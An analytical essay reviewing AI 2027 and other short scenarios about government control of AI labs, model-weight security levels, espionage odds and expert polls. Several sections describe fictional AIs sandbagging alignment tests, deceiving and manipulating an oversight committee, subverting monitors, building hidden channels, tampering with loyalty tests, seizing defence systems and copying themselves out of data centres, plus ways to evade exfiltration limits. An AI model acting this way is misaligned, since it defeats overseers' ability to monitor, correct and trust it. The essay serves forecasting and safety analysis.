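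The silo also leaks from the start because several of its members are spies, and limiting access to a short list of people doesn't keep out spies who are already on it. Many of them spy unwillingly because the authorities can threaten their families in China.

### The February briefing and the theft

In February, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and AISI. It does so partly out of caution, because only the executive branch can still stop the company and the White House might find out about the model anyway. Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too poorly informed to intervene. A friendly White House can also cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps hold back OpenBrain's competitors.

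The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, which can find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, where the top place always goes to whatever crisis is under way.

This jump in priority leads to little action. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but other cabinet officials call that premature. A staffer writes a memo with options ranging from no new action to a full takeover. The President listens to his advisers from the technology industry, who argue that nationalisation would ruin the company that produces the gains. He adds some security requirements to the defence contract and postpones the larger decision.

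The new terms come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2. China's leaders recognise the model's value and order the theft, which depends on an insider with legitimate high-level access who may be willing, coerced or deceived. Russia also tries to steal the model but starts too late and fails. A monitoring program that runs on Agent-1 detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House.

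The White House then adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team to prevent another theft of weights. They are the first government staff with a security job inside the company. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the White House keeps OpenBrain on "a shorter leash", but they don't say whether these personnel can overrule the company's managers, so the arrangement could range from close cooperation to direct state management.

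The strengthened team shuts most connections between the data centres and the outside world. It leaves some open, with closer monitoring and another layer of encryption, because the sites that train the model must constantly exchange weights and slowing those links would hold up research too much.

Kokotajlo and Lifland later note that OpenBrain loses relatively little research time by closing many of its high-speed internet connections. The company could therefore have put much of this protection in place before the theft, and in the story it loses Agent-2 largely because it waited. A well-funded operation might still have succeeded, since Kokotajlo and Lifland say closing connections does not guarantee protection against China's most intensive effort.

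The President also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent in return. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has already disconnected its most important site from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

### Clearances in May

By May 2027, the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, which codes better than the best human programmers. They agree that AGI is probably close but disagree about what that would mean, and for now they focus on security.

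They think the weights are reasonably safe. A similar operation would now need more than three months to copy Agent-3, and US intelligence agencies expect to notice if China prepares a bigger one. Secrets are the remaining weak point, because OpenBrain's staff still work in an ordinary San Francisco office, and they go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. Aschenbrenner complained of much the same thing in 2024.

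The contract now requires everyone working on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance within two months. The government speeds up the process, and most employees get theirs in time. OpenBrain sidelines or fires the others, who include foreigners, people whose political views look suspicious, and AI safety sympathisers. Officials fear that the sympathisers might tell the public what the company is doing.

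The tighter security doesn't fully stop spying or leaks. One spy remains, who is not a Chinese national. AI 2027 suggests the spy may be acting because of blackmail, sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, or a mistaken belief that the information is going to some other country or organisation. Excluding foreigners would not guard against any of these. In October an insider leaks to the press.

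Losing the staff hurt OpenBrain less than it would have a year earlier, because AI now does so much of the research. Dean similarly argues that automated research allows a company to put its staff into much smaller silos. But even in June, with a multiplier of 10, removing every human researcher would halve the speed of research.

Some trailing American companies adopt similar measures. Allied governments learn almost nothing. OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it counts only public release as deployment, and Agent-3 has not been released publicly.

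OpenBrain can still sell AI under these rules. In July it announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3. Outside evaluators get the model only a week before launch and find that someone with the weights could retrain it to help amateurs make biological weapons. The government thinks terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The release goes ahead because customers can use the model only on OpenBrain's servers, where it reliably refuses such requests. Rival companies ask for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but the President already supports OpenBrain.

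### Orders in August

When AI doubled or tripled the speed of research, officials could think of it as a very good assistant. In August it makes research 25 times faster, and they can see that the AIs are doing most of the work. Defence officials begin to plan for events they had recently considered far-fetched, such as AI undermining nuclear deterrence or one country's six-month lead in hacking leaving another defenceless. The mood among officials inside the silo is as grim as in the worst years of the Cold War.

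The White House orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further. It also wiretaps the company's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. AI 2027 gives no legal basis for either measure. Earlier demands were terms of a contract OpenBrain had signed, but these read as orders from the President's staff.

The wiretaps expose China's spy only after China has learned what Agent-3 can do, how OpenBrain designed it and what the company plans for Agent-4. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. Without the spy, it has to train its own models, and tighter American export rules on chips make that harder.

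The US government also prepares for worse outcomes. It draws up a plan to seize the trailing American companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a huge legal and political fight if the chief executives resist. The Pentagon plans physical attacks on Chinese data centres.

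A small group of officials considers what to do if an AI escapes human control. Intelligence agencies mainly fear that it would seek a foreign enemy's protection, and nobody knows how to prevent that. The government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency system for shutting down any data centre where people detect something suspicious. Allies finally get limited access to a few isolated copies of Agent-3.

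### OpenBrain's AI takes over its defences

In September, OpenBrain begins using Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed and puts them in charge of its cybersecurity. Some copies watch the network for suspicious traffic, others constantly try to break in, and others repair the weaknesses found. Agent-4 is the obvious choice because it can hack better than any person and OpenBrain fears Chinese infiltration.

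Agent-1 was already watching for thefts in February, so OpenBrain is extending a practice that had worked well when it gives Agent-4 control of its defences against China. But Agent-4 is the system OpenBrain most needs to watch, because it doesn't share the goals that OpenBrain tried to give it. It has learned to value success at its tasks and faster AI progress, and it secretly plans to build a successor loyal to itself.

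The company uses copies of Agent-3 to check every line of code and report anything odd, but Agent-4 is much smarter than Agent-3. AI 2027 allots 1 per cent of the computing budget to monitoring. If the monitor needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, that is enough to check about a tenth of Agent-4's processing. The military and intelligence personnel who joined the security team in February play no part in this episode, and it is unclear whether anyone consulted them about the handover.

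OpenBrain's researchers notice that Agent-4 performs better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been deliberately doing badly. Tools that read its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and taking over at odd moments. The safety team writes a memo and wants to stop using the model. Company leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

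### The Oversight Committee in October

In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The public, which already disliked AI, learns about Agent-4 for the first time. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and researchers. Allied governments discover that Washington had shown them only outdated models, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause.

The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress, now also worries that the AI may be out of control, that one private company has too much power, and that AI is taking people's jobs. It expands the defence contract again to create an Oversight Committee, on which several government employees and OpenBrain's leaders jointly manage the company. The contract began about a year earlier as an agreement to buy services.

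Even then, the government's power has limits. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but gives up after intense employee protests. The committee evidently has ten voting members at the branching point, because both endings begin with a 6–4 vote. AI 2027 doesn't say how many of the ten work for the government or how anyone voted, so readers can't tell whether officials could outvote the company.

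The safety researchers argue to the committee that the whole project depends on an AI that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and a pause would give away the American lead. The chief executive proposes more safety training and better monitoring, while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

### The same vote with two results

The story splits here into two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the branching point and wrote a slowdown ending in which people keep control. Kokotajlo and Lifland say this one was harder to write because the situation was already so bad. The team thinks slowing down is the better choice but doesn't endorse many of the other decisions in either ending. It also warns that its guesses become even less certain from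 here, because predicting AIs smarter than people is like predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes a few quick repairs that remove the warning signs but leave the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests, and the company is using Agent-5 by November. Agent-5 hides evidence that would make the committee stop and produces evidence that reassures it. The committee gives it more and more freedom to beat China. Some copies work in extra-secure facilities with classified information, but Agent-5 has built in hidden ways to pass on what they learn. By mid-2028 it has completely subverted the monitoring system, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone.

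The government's security measures fail in this ending even though China never steals another model. They protect OpenBrain's files from outsiders and limit what employees can reveal. The committee is the only body that could stop the AI itself, and it relies on evidence that the AI can manipulate.

In the slowdown ending, public pressure and its own fears lead the committee to vote 6 to 4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 had been using to coordinate. Many earlier security measures had removed people from the work, but OpenBrain now quickly vets and brings in several dozen outside alignment experts, about five times as many as it had before. They help to catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts it down and trains Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in readable English.

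OpenBrain has lost time, and DeepCent is catching up. In November the President turns to the August plan, but by agreement instead of force. The leaders of the other American AI companies accept what Kokotajlo and colleagues call "soft nationalization" in exchange for a place in the project. The President uses the DPA to close the AGI programmes of the five strongest rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Their leaders bring no lawsuits and accept token payments. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power grows from 20 to 50 per cent. American companies own about 70 per cent in total, but the rest of that is in small clusters, does critical work or would be too hard to secure to the required standard.

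In AI 2027, the committee now has between five and ten technology executives and a similar number of officials, including the President. The whole committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. All members can read the records of every conversation with the AI, except those of ordinary customers, so no member can secretly use it to plot against the others. A few executives and members of the security team could train the AIs to be secretly loyal to them. Some people on the project are tempted to do this, but they doubt their allies, and the loyalty would be hard to hide because the AI's reasoning is readable.

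By December 2027 both countries have what the story calls extreme security measures, and neither can do much damage to the other through hacking. Defence still takes time, though less for OpenBrain than for DeepCent, which has to test its data repeatedly for tampering. American attacks and the fear of them slow DeepCent's research by about 25 per cent. In February 2028 OpenBrain, with still more capable AIs, is slowing China's progress by 40 per cent.

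This ending avoids human extinction but leaves a small committee with enormous power. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee would eventually have to either give that power to democratic institutions or use its AI to undermine them, and consider both outcomes plausible.

### China centralises first

The Chinese government starts taking control of AI research in mid-2026, while OpenBrain still manages its own security. The country's leader has long distrusted software companies, but party hawks persuade him that he can't ignore the AI race, and he orders the nationalisation of Chinese AI research. Companies begin by sharing ideas, and by the end of the year they share model weights and divide work between their data centres. Over about a year, the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent.

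The state also creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station, with a giant data centre and guarded offices and homes for researchers, who are to move there later. More than 80 per cent of China's new AI chips go to the zone, rising to over 90 per cent by the end of 2026. By February 2027 it holds 40 per cent of the country's AI computing power, protected by an air gap and internal silos, so the American sabotage campaign does little immediate harm. In August it holds 60 per cent, equivalent to about 5 million of Nvidia's 2024-era H100 chips. DeepCent uses another 15 per cent elsewhere for less sensitive work.

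The US wants to stop China from stealing its models, while Dean says that China, which is behind and has less worth stealing, mainly fears American sabotage. He expects China to take few precautions with its algorithmic secrets until it has stolen Agent-2 and nearly caught up. After that, China can silo and monitor its researchers quickly because it is already centrally organised, and he predicts that it will reach the highest level of protection for weights a few months before the US.

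Centralisation doesn't give China the lead. Its companies have 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2026 and 10 per cent by August 2027, and stolen models can't make up for that. Putting so much in one place also creates a single target, so DeepCent has to work more cautiously and add more internal checks. The guarded zone doesn't protect China from its own AI either. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats suspect DeepCent-2 has tampered with the tests of its loyalty and ask how long it has been running security at China's data centres. The Chinese AI is disloyal, and in 2030 Chinese AIs help to overthrow the government.

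### What Washington never does

The government considers full nationalisation in February 2027 but never carries it out. The President accepts that it would harm the company he depends on, so with each new fear he takes a little more control of OpenBrain without taking ownership. The merger under the Defense Production Act (DPA) goes furthest, but the rival companies' leaders consent to it and receive seats in the new structure. In the race ending, the DPA remains a contingency plan.

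The US also never moves its leading AI work to a single air-gapped site. By late 2025, OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on a network of data centres across the country, joined by fibre-optic cables fast enough for the centres to work almost as one. Kokotajlo and Lifland are unsure whether those cables, and especially their junctions, are safe from eavesdroppers. A single site would have removed that risk, but the government steps in only after OpenBrain has built the network, when closing the links would delay its training. China starts with fewer chips and can send most new ones to one place.

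OpenBrain's researchers do not move to a guarded compound in 2027. Dean expects the US to relocate them and air-gap their work only in 2028, after another three to six months of effort that relies mainly on superhuman AI for surveillance and security decisions. In the race ending, Agent-5 would make those decisions.

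## The numbers behind AI 2027's security levels

The security levels in the story come from Dean's *Security Forecast*, which follows the race ending and stops at December 2027. He estimates how well each country guards its models, how good AIs become at hacking, and how likely an AI is to seize the servers it runs on. Most of the numbers are his own judgement. Polls of security professionals informed some of them, and he warns that many are highly uncertain.

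### What WSL and SSL measure

Dean defines a Weights Security Level (WSL) for each of RAND's five classes of attacker. A lab has reached a given level if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping an attacker of that class from stealing its best model's weights in under two months.

AI 2027's Secrets Security Level (SSL) is based on the most useful 10 kilobytes of what a lab learned in the past month, roughly 1,700 words of plain text. The lab passes if it has a 95 per cent chance of preventing the attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of that.

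The two-month deadline makes WSL4 easier to reach than RAND's SL4. RAND's fourth class of attacker can spend a year on one operation. Dean gives that attacker the same budget but counts the weights as safe if copying them would take longer than two months. The deadline suits a scenario in which a new model overtakes the old one every few months. It also lets a lab reach WSL4 mostly by slowing theft, without most of the measures on RAND's list.

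### Both countries to the end of 2027

Dean estimates each country's security level at six dates, using decimals to show progress towards the next level, so a lab at 3.8 is still at level 3.

| Date | US weights | China weights | US secrets | China secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| December 2025 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| December 2026 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
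| April 2027 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| August 2027 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| December 2027 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

In AI 2027, China starts far behind on weight security because DeepSeek was giving its models away and had little to guard. China catches up during 2026 and then stays slightly ahead, because its government starts helping with security months before the US government does. By mid-2027 China also has most of its AI effort at one site, so it has a single perimeter to guard and doesn't need fast links to other sites.

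China's other reason to hurry is the threat of sabotage. Dean expects American hackers to slow Chinese research by 10 per cent in August 2027 and 40 per cent in December, while Chinese hackers never slow American research by more than 5 per cent. A panel he surveyed estimated, on average, that the American AI would have to be about 23 times better at hacking, measured by the length of the hacking tasks each AI could do, for the US to gain an extra month's lead within three months. He forecasts a fourfold American advantage in August and a fiftyfold one in December. An air gap is therefore worthwhile for China even if nobody wants to steal a Chinese model.

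Dean writes that China reaches WSL5 a few months before the US, but his table lists both countries at 5.0 in December. Both can be true, because the table skips from August to December and China could have reached that level in the autumn.

Dean gives two dates for when the US reaches SSL5 for its secrets, December 2027 in the table and 2028 in the text. The text is probably the better guide, because it includes the reasoning. Dean thought that in late 2024 a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to get an important method out of an American lab. He doesn't expect labs to change their offices or their treatment of staff much before 2027. After the theft, the government helps to cut the number of people with access, but one spy probably remains among the last 200, which makes SSL5 almost impossible. The spy loses access when the number falls to about 100. The lab then still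 has to relocate its researchers and air-gap their work, which delays SSL5 until 2028.

China briefly overtakes the US at protecting secrets in the summer of 2027, once it has nearly caught up in AI and has a reason to isolate its researchers. It falls behind again by December because its AIs are worse at the surveillance that both countries now depend on.

### Three months to copy a file

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, China copies Agent-2 in under two hours. The data centre can send out about 100 gigabytes a second. The thieves take 100 gigabytes from each of 25 servers, at less than 1 gigabyte a second per server, so the extra traffic doesn't stand out much. The data is encrypted when it leaves, but the thieves have an insider's administrator access to the servers that hold the key, so they can decrypt it in China.

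By May, OpenBrain has closed many of its fast connections, and a similar attempt on Agent-3's file of about 10 terabytes would take more than three months. Neither the story nor Dean's forecast gives the speed this implies, but moving 10 terabytes in three months, or about 7.8 million seconds, works out to about 1.3 megabytes a second, so the thieves could copy the file no faster than that. Many home internet connections are faster, and the data centre's old capacity was nearly 80,000 times greater.

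That 1.3 megabytes a second is a limit on what thieves can take unnoticed, so OpenBrain could send out more if it inspected the excess. Closing connections also makes inspection easier, because a slow leak is much harder to hide when little else is leaving than in 100 gigabytes a second of ordinary traffic.

AI 2027 attributes part of the improvement to Agent-3's larger file, since it puts Agent-2's at only 2.5 terabytes. But it also says that Agent-2 has five trillion parameters stored at half precision, which normally takes two bytes per parameter. That would make the file 10 terabytes, the same as Agent-3's, and the slower connections would account for the whole difference. The two-hour theft would still be possible, because each server would have to send 400 gigabytes, which takes about seven minutes at 1 gigabyte a second.

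A fixed speed limit protects less as files get smaller. Dean expects the best model's file to peak at 10 terabytes in April 2027 and shrink to 5 by December, because automated research makes models more efficient. At 1.3 megabytes a second, stealing 5 terabytes would take about six weeks, which is inside his two-month deadline. OpenBrain would have to cut the speed by another quarter to stay at WSL4. Agent-3-mini, the cheaper model that OpenBrain releases in July, might be even easier to steal. It costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-3, and if its file is also a tenth of the size, stealing it would take nine days.

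None of this protects secrets, because at the same speed the kilobyte that breaks an SSL would take less than a millisecond to steal.

### Is the quick fix too convenient?

The plot requires China to steal one model and then fail to steal the next two. China fails mainly because of one cheap measure that OpenBrain takes just after the first theft.

The forecast and the story also differ on when OpenBrain should have restricted fast connections out of its data centres. Dean describes this as the main challenge in reaching WSL3 and expects American labs to take it on in 2026. OpenBrain is supposed to have reached SL3 by the middle of that year, yet in February 2027 its data centre can still send out 100 gigabytes a second, and the thieves depend on that. If OpenBrain had restricted these connections in 2026, as Dean expects of a lab at WSL3, the two-hour theft would probably have been impossible.

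Thieves could also get around a slow connection. They could shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, which would make the model slightly worse. They could tap the links between training sites, which OpenBrain has to keep fast. They could carry the weights out on a drive, and in August some Chinese officials suggest breaking into a data centre. Or, instead of stealing the file, they could train their own model to imitate the answers of one that OpenBrain sells. Much of a model's skill may now come from reinforcement learning late in its training, and that part might be easier to copy from answers than the whole model.

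The best reply is that AI 2027 claims only that the fix makes another theft slow, and relies on American intelligence agencies to notice a bigger attempt. A slow theft is also worth less, because if China started copying Agent-3 in May, it would finish in August, only a month before Agent-4 arrives. Every extra week would also give the defenders another chance to spot the theft.

Even an old copy of Agent-3 would help China a lot, though, because in August OpenBrain's AIs speed up its research by a factor of 25 and DeepCent's by a factor of only 10. The reply makes it believable that the quick fix prevents a repeat of the February theft. It gives much less reason to think that a determined state would succeed only once in 2027, and the story would be different if China got Agent-3 as well.

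### One spy among two hundred

Dean counts an employee as having privileged access if the lab lets them see more than a tenth of the month's 20 most valuable kilobytes. (His SSL test uses the top 10.) Some of these employees are "compromised", meaning they pass secrets to the other country, willingly or under coercion. For each country's leading project, he estimates how many employees have privileged access and how many of those are compromised.

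| Date | US: with access | US: compromised | China: with access | China: compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 400 | 3 |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 300 | 1 |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

He starts from a rate of 0.5 per cent, which he says roughly matches the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's thousand most important staff. The rate rises to 1 per cent in 2026 as foreign intelligence services take more interest. After that, he assumes that more intensive recruiting by those services and stricter screening roughly offset each other, until the screening has the larger effect.

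These rates explain why the story cuts access so sharply. Suppose each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of being compromised, and that one person's case has no bearing on another's. The chance of at least one spy is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Dean doesn't do this calculation, but his rates and headcounts give these results:

| People with access | Chance of a spy at 0.5% each | Chance of a spy at 1% each |
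|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | almost certain | almost certain |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% |

With 2,000 people, a lab should expect 10 to 20 spies, and catching one or two of them makes little difference. With 200 it should expect one or two, and with 100 it has a reasonable chance of having none. A company could hardly run its research with so few people in 2025, but it can later in the story because AIs do most of the work by then.

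Cutting access to 100 people doesn't by itself get a lab to SSL5. If a single spy is enough to leak a kilobyte, a 95 per cent chance of safety allows at most a 5 per cent chance of having a spy. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of being one, only ten people can have access. To keep 100, a lab has to push that rate below about one in 2,000, a tenth of the rate Dean starts from, or watch its staff so closely that a spy can't get anything out. His figure of zero for December 2027 is optimistic unless the vetting and surveillance are extremely good.

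The independence assumption is certainly wrong in detail. A flaw in the vetting could let in several spies at once, and one spy might recruit another. If spies cluster like this and the average rate stays the same, a lab is more likely to have no spies, but a lab that has any will tend to have more of them. A foreign service would also concentrate on the most important researchers, who are the ones a lab keeps when it cuts its list. Cutting the list from 2,000 people to 200 would then remove fewer than nine in ten of the spies.

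The panel Dean consulted estimated a slightly lower risk than his starting rate would give. It put the chance of at least one spy or coerced person among 200 leading researchers in a US government project at 51 per cent, even if the project selected its people to avoid this. For a Chinese project, the figure was about 32 per cent. Under the same independence assumption, 51 per cent implies a rate of roughly 0.36 per cent per person, which gives about a 30 per cent chance of at least one such person among 100.

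### Two small polls

That panel had ten members and met on Zoom on 23 January 2025. An earlier poll, at a workshop in Berkeley on 16 November 2024, drew responses from 27 of 30 people. The polls were anonymous. Dean describes the respondents as security professionals at AI security workshops.

The November poll was probably taken at the AI Security Forum's *AI Security and Global Catastrophic Risk Workshop*, which was announced for the same date and place. The organisers wanted experienced security specialists who were interested in AI, ideally with a background in hardware or in fields such as defence and health. They took applications through a form and limited the group to between 20 and 40 people. One aim was to introduce participants to the arguments that AI could cause a global catastrophe. People who choose to spend a Saturday on that are probably more worried about AI than most of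 their colleagues, and Dean doesn't say whether they voted before or after hearing the arguments.

The November group gave these answers:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a leading US model's weights before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No company will achieve SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| With AI security as the top US defence priority and over $100 billion, SL5 for a whole leading AI project would take less than six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

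Dean reads the second row as a consensus that SL5 will probably need government help. Seventeen out of 27 is a clear majority, but the statement combined two claims, so someone could agree either because companies won't spend the money unless the law requires it or because companies can't do the job without the government's expertise. Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project depends on the second reason, and the poll doesn't show how many people agreed because of it.

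The third row is relevant to Dean's forecast that a top-priority government effort takes a lab from WSL3 to WSL5 in about 12 months. Most respondents thought that six months would be too short even with enormous funding. They did not say how much longer it would take, so their answer is compatible with both his 12 months and the five years that an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum allowed for research on SL5.

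Dean got the rest of the timetable from the January panel, and he adjusted its answers towards the story:

- The panel gave a 47 per cent chance that, if a state stole a leading US model in 2027, the US government would find out within a month. He raised that slightly and had the government find out within four weeks.
- It gave a 33 per cent chance that, if the government learned that China had stolen a highly capable hacking model, it would urgently bring security up to SL5 within six months. He settled on 12 months.
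- It gave a 41.5 per cent chance that the data centre of Stargate, OpenAI's huge construction project, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028. He raised that too, and forecast WSL5 for the leading American project at about the end of 2027.

He made the last change because the scenario has faster AI progress and more government involvement than the future in general. That is fair for a forecast of what would happen inside the scenario, but the panel thought SL5 by 2028 less likely than not, so the 12 months are more Dean's estimate than the panel's. The American effort also has less than 12 months, because the theft that prompts it happens in February. That leaves ten months to reach WSL5 by December, in addition to whatever work OpenBrain had already done.

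### When the thief is the model

WSL and SSL measure protection against people. In the last part of the forecast, Dean asks whether an AI could break out of the data centre where it runs. He measures its hacking skill by the longest tasks it completes half the time, counted in the hours a top five-person team would need. The hacking horizon of OpenBrain's best model rises from 5 hours in December 2026 to 400 in August 2027 and 200,000 in December 2027.

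The January panel considered an AI that does research inside a data centre at SL4. On average, its members thought the AI would need a time horizon of about 271 days to take full control of its own server, and about 303 days to copy itself out past the human defences. Dean converts both to roughly 3,000 working hours, which OpenBrain's AI reaches around October 2027, the month after the company hands its cybersecurity to Agent-4.

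He gives OpenBrain's model a 30 per cent chance of being able to copy itself out by December, even though the lab is at WSL5 by then. For DeepCent's weaker model, he first got 50 per cent from the panel's answers, then cut it to 10 because of the extra security. Neither figure is zero because an AI that works inside the data centre is well placed to find mistakes in the defences. By that stage the AI may also be writing most of the security code, and it could leave itself a way out.

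## Shorter scenarios of 2024–2025, from emergency help to seizure

Dean ends his forecast with the possibility that the model steals itself. Clymer built a story around that danger two months before *AI 2027* appeared. His story and the other scenarios in this section are much shorter than *AI 2027*, and each covers the government's part in a few sentences or paragraphs. Their writers also disagree more about the government's role, which ranges from lending a few experts to taking the company from its owners.

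### Help from the NSA, with the danger already inside

In Clymer's story, staff from the NSA and US Cyber Command, which handles the military's hacking and network defence, help the company protect its model's weights as December 2025 approaches. No theft prompts this help, which comes more than a year before military and intelligence personnel join OpenBrain's security team in *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner asked for this kind of early cooperation between labs and government.

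The agencies came to keep Chinese or Russian hackers away from a file, but they are in effect helping to guard U3, the model they should be worrying about, which is secretly taking over the company's systems.

Outside security would still help somewhat against such a model. To escape, the model has to move its weights out of the building, and they are the same large file a spy would have to move. Outside connections as slow as OpenBrain's after the theft would delay either of them for months. Aschenbrenner's rule that several people must approve code would also catch some of what a dishonest model tried.

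These measures depend on whoever enforces them. A model that controls the software measuring outgoing traffic can falsify the figures. At SL4, RAND wants the limit on outgoing traffic enforced by hardware, which is harder to change from inside, though the model might persuade or pay an employee to change it. The model may also not need to leave. It can spoil safety research, hide test results and shape its successor from the company's own computers, and guards at the perimeter would not detect this because nothing leaves the company.

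An NSA team could also help guard against sabotage by the model if its assignment were changed. It could keep records on machines the model can't reach, inspect the model with tools the model didn't write, and control an off switch that doesn't depend on the company's network. Intelligence agencies have long experience looking for traitors among their own staff, but a model writes code and runs experiments in huge quantities, so its sabotage would look much like its ordinary work.

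Canadian officials considered what a government could do at that point. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About thirty people from government, research and industry worked through possible futures for 2030. *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the exercise. In its bleakest scenario, one or more superintelligent AIs escape human control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota tell governments to think of the AI in that scenario as the enemy itself, though most planners picture AI as a tool in an enemy's hands.

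Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments should be able to detect such an AI early and isolate or destroy the data centre it runs in. If it has already got out, governments may have to shut down the internet and large parts of the world's digital infrastructure, so they need analogue backups in advance. The two also recommend air gaps around critical systems elsewhere, to keep the AI out.

A company could disconnect its own servers, but only governments could take the other measures, so the case for state involvement here holds even without a threat of espionage. It assumes, though, that someone would notice the problem in time. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think prevention is far safer than response, because the AI might avoid detection and then persuade people not to act while it gained strength.

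They are describing a superintelligence, which they compare, while admitting the comparison is imperfect, to a corporation building a power plant while a colony of ants tries to stop it. A weaker model would be easier to contain. Dean's panel thought that only an AI with very advanced hacking skills could break out of an SL4 data centre. So the kind of help Clymer describes could be quite useful for a while, as long as the model isn't running the security.

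### Seizure by emergency powers

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) opens with a three-paragraph story. Marine Corps University Press published the article on 12 February 2026, a little later than the other scenarios. Ben Zweibelson directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command, but the views are his own and the story does not indicate what the military plans to do.

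In Zweibelson's scenario, OpenAI announces "preliminary" AGI in late 2026, with evidence that it exceeds the smartest humans, and other companies make similar advances. He uses "AGI" to mean an intellect far beyond human ability in every relevant field, which most of the other writers call superintelligence. Superintelligence therefore arrives about a year earlier than in *AI 2027* and several years earlier than in Aschenbrenner's scenario.

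Western governments respond with new rules and nonproliferation agreements, meant to keep hostile states and rogue actors from getting or copying the technology. The companies object that the rules will never work. Some sue to block a government takeover, but the Supreme Court rules for the government, citing "existential weapon-like threats to civilization". In 2027 China announces its own AGI, apparently built by stealing from several Silicon Valley labs and reverse-engineering what it took. The same year, the US government announces emergency powers to seize control of OpenAI and similar systems.

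This is the only scenario here in which companies take the government to court. The rival labs in *AI 2027* give in without a lawsuit. Zweibelson's Supreme Court sides with the government, but in 1952 the real Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, since Congress had given him no power to do so. Zweibelson doesn't name a law that grants the emergency powers in his scenario, so it is hard to judge how likely the real Court would be to rule the same way.

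The seizure is too late to give the US a monopoly. Zweibelson doesn't say whether it comes before or after the Chinese announcement. If it comes after, Washington takes over labs whose secrets China already has. If it comes before, either the government fails to stop the theft or the theft had already happened without anyone knowing. He mentions no vetting, guards or isolated networks after the seizure, and gives no other reason to think the labs become more secure.

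For a few years the seizure still seems to turn out well. Between 2028 and 2030 the government uses the new systems for health care, science and defence, and nearly all Americans become rich. The United States is also in a new cold war with China. The American AGI asks the country's leaders for unrestricted access to every defence system, insisting that nothing else can stop a Chinese AGI. On 27 May 2030 it takes total control of the defence systems. Within twelve hours the Chinese system concludes that an attack is nearly certain and responds, and the two AGIs destroy each other and almost all advanced technology.

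Agent-5 in *AI 2027* also gets more freedom by playing on fear of China. In both stories the state takes control partly to protect itself from a foreign rival, and that fear then makes it easier for the AI to ask for more. In Zweibelson's story, one of the 2026 agreements forbids any AGI to harm a human being of any nationality. The machines appear to obey it, wrecking everything people depend on without attacking the people directly.

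The story is an illustration, and Zweibelson doesn't argue that each step would follow from the last. He wants to convince military readers that conventional strategy can't contain AGI. He scorns people who trust AGI's inventors to prevent leaks or to cut off its power if it misbehaves. Because he expects such safeguards to fail, he has little reason to describe them. He also borrows from *Situational Awareness*, including its comparison between AGI and the step from atomic to thermonuclear weapons, so his agreement with Aschenbrenner about a government takeover isn't independent support for it.

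### A lockdown before the machines do the work

Nikola Jurkovic puts the government's move earlier, in late 2026, and expects it to follow from what officials can already see. His Effective Altruism Forum post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2024), gives a median expectation of three years until AGI, defined as a system able to do 95 per cent of the remote work that existed in 2022. It appeared on 22 December 2024, before Clymer's story and *AI 2027*. Jurkovic had led small workshops on short timelines and taken part in several wargames. He drew on about fifty participants, though he says the thoughts are mostly his own.

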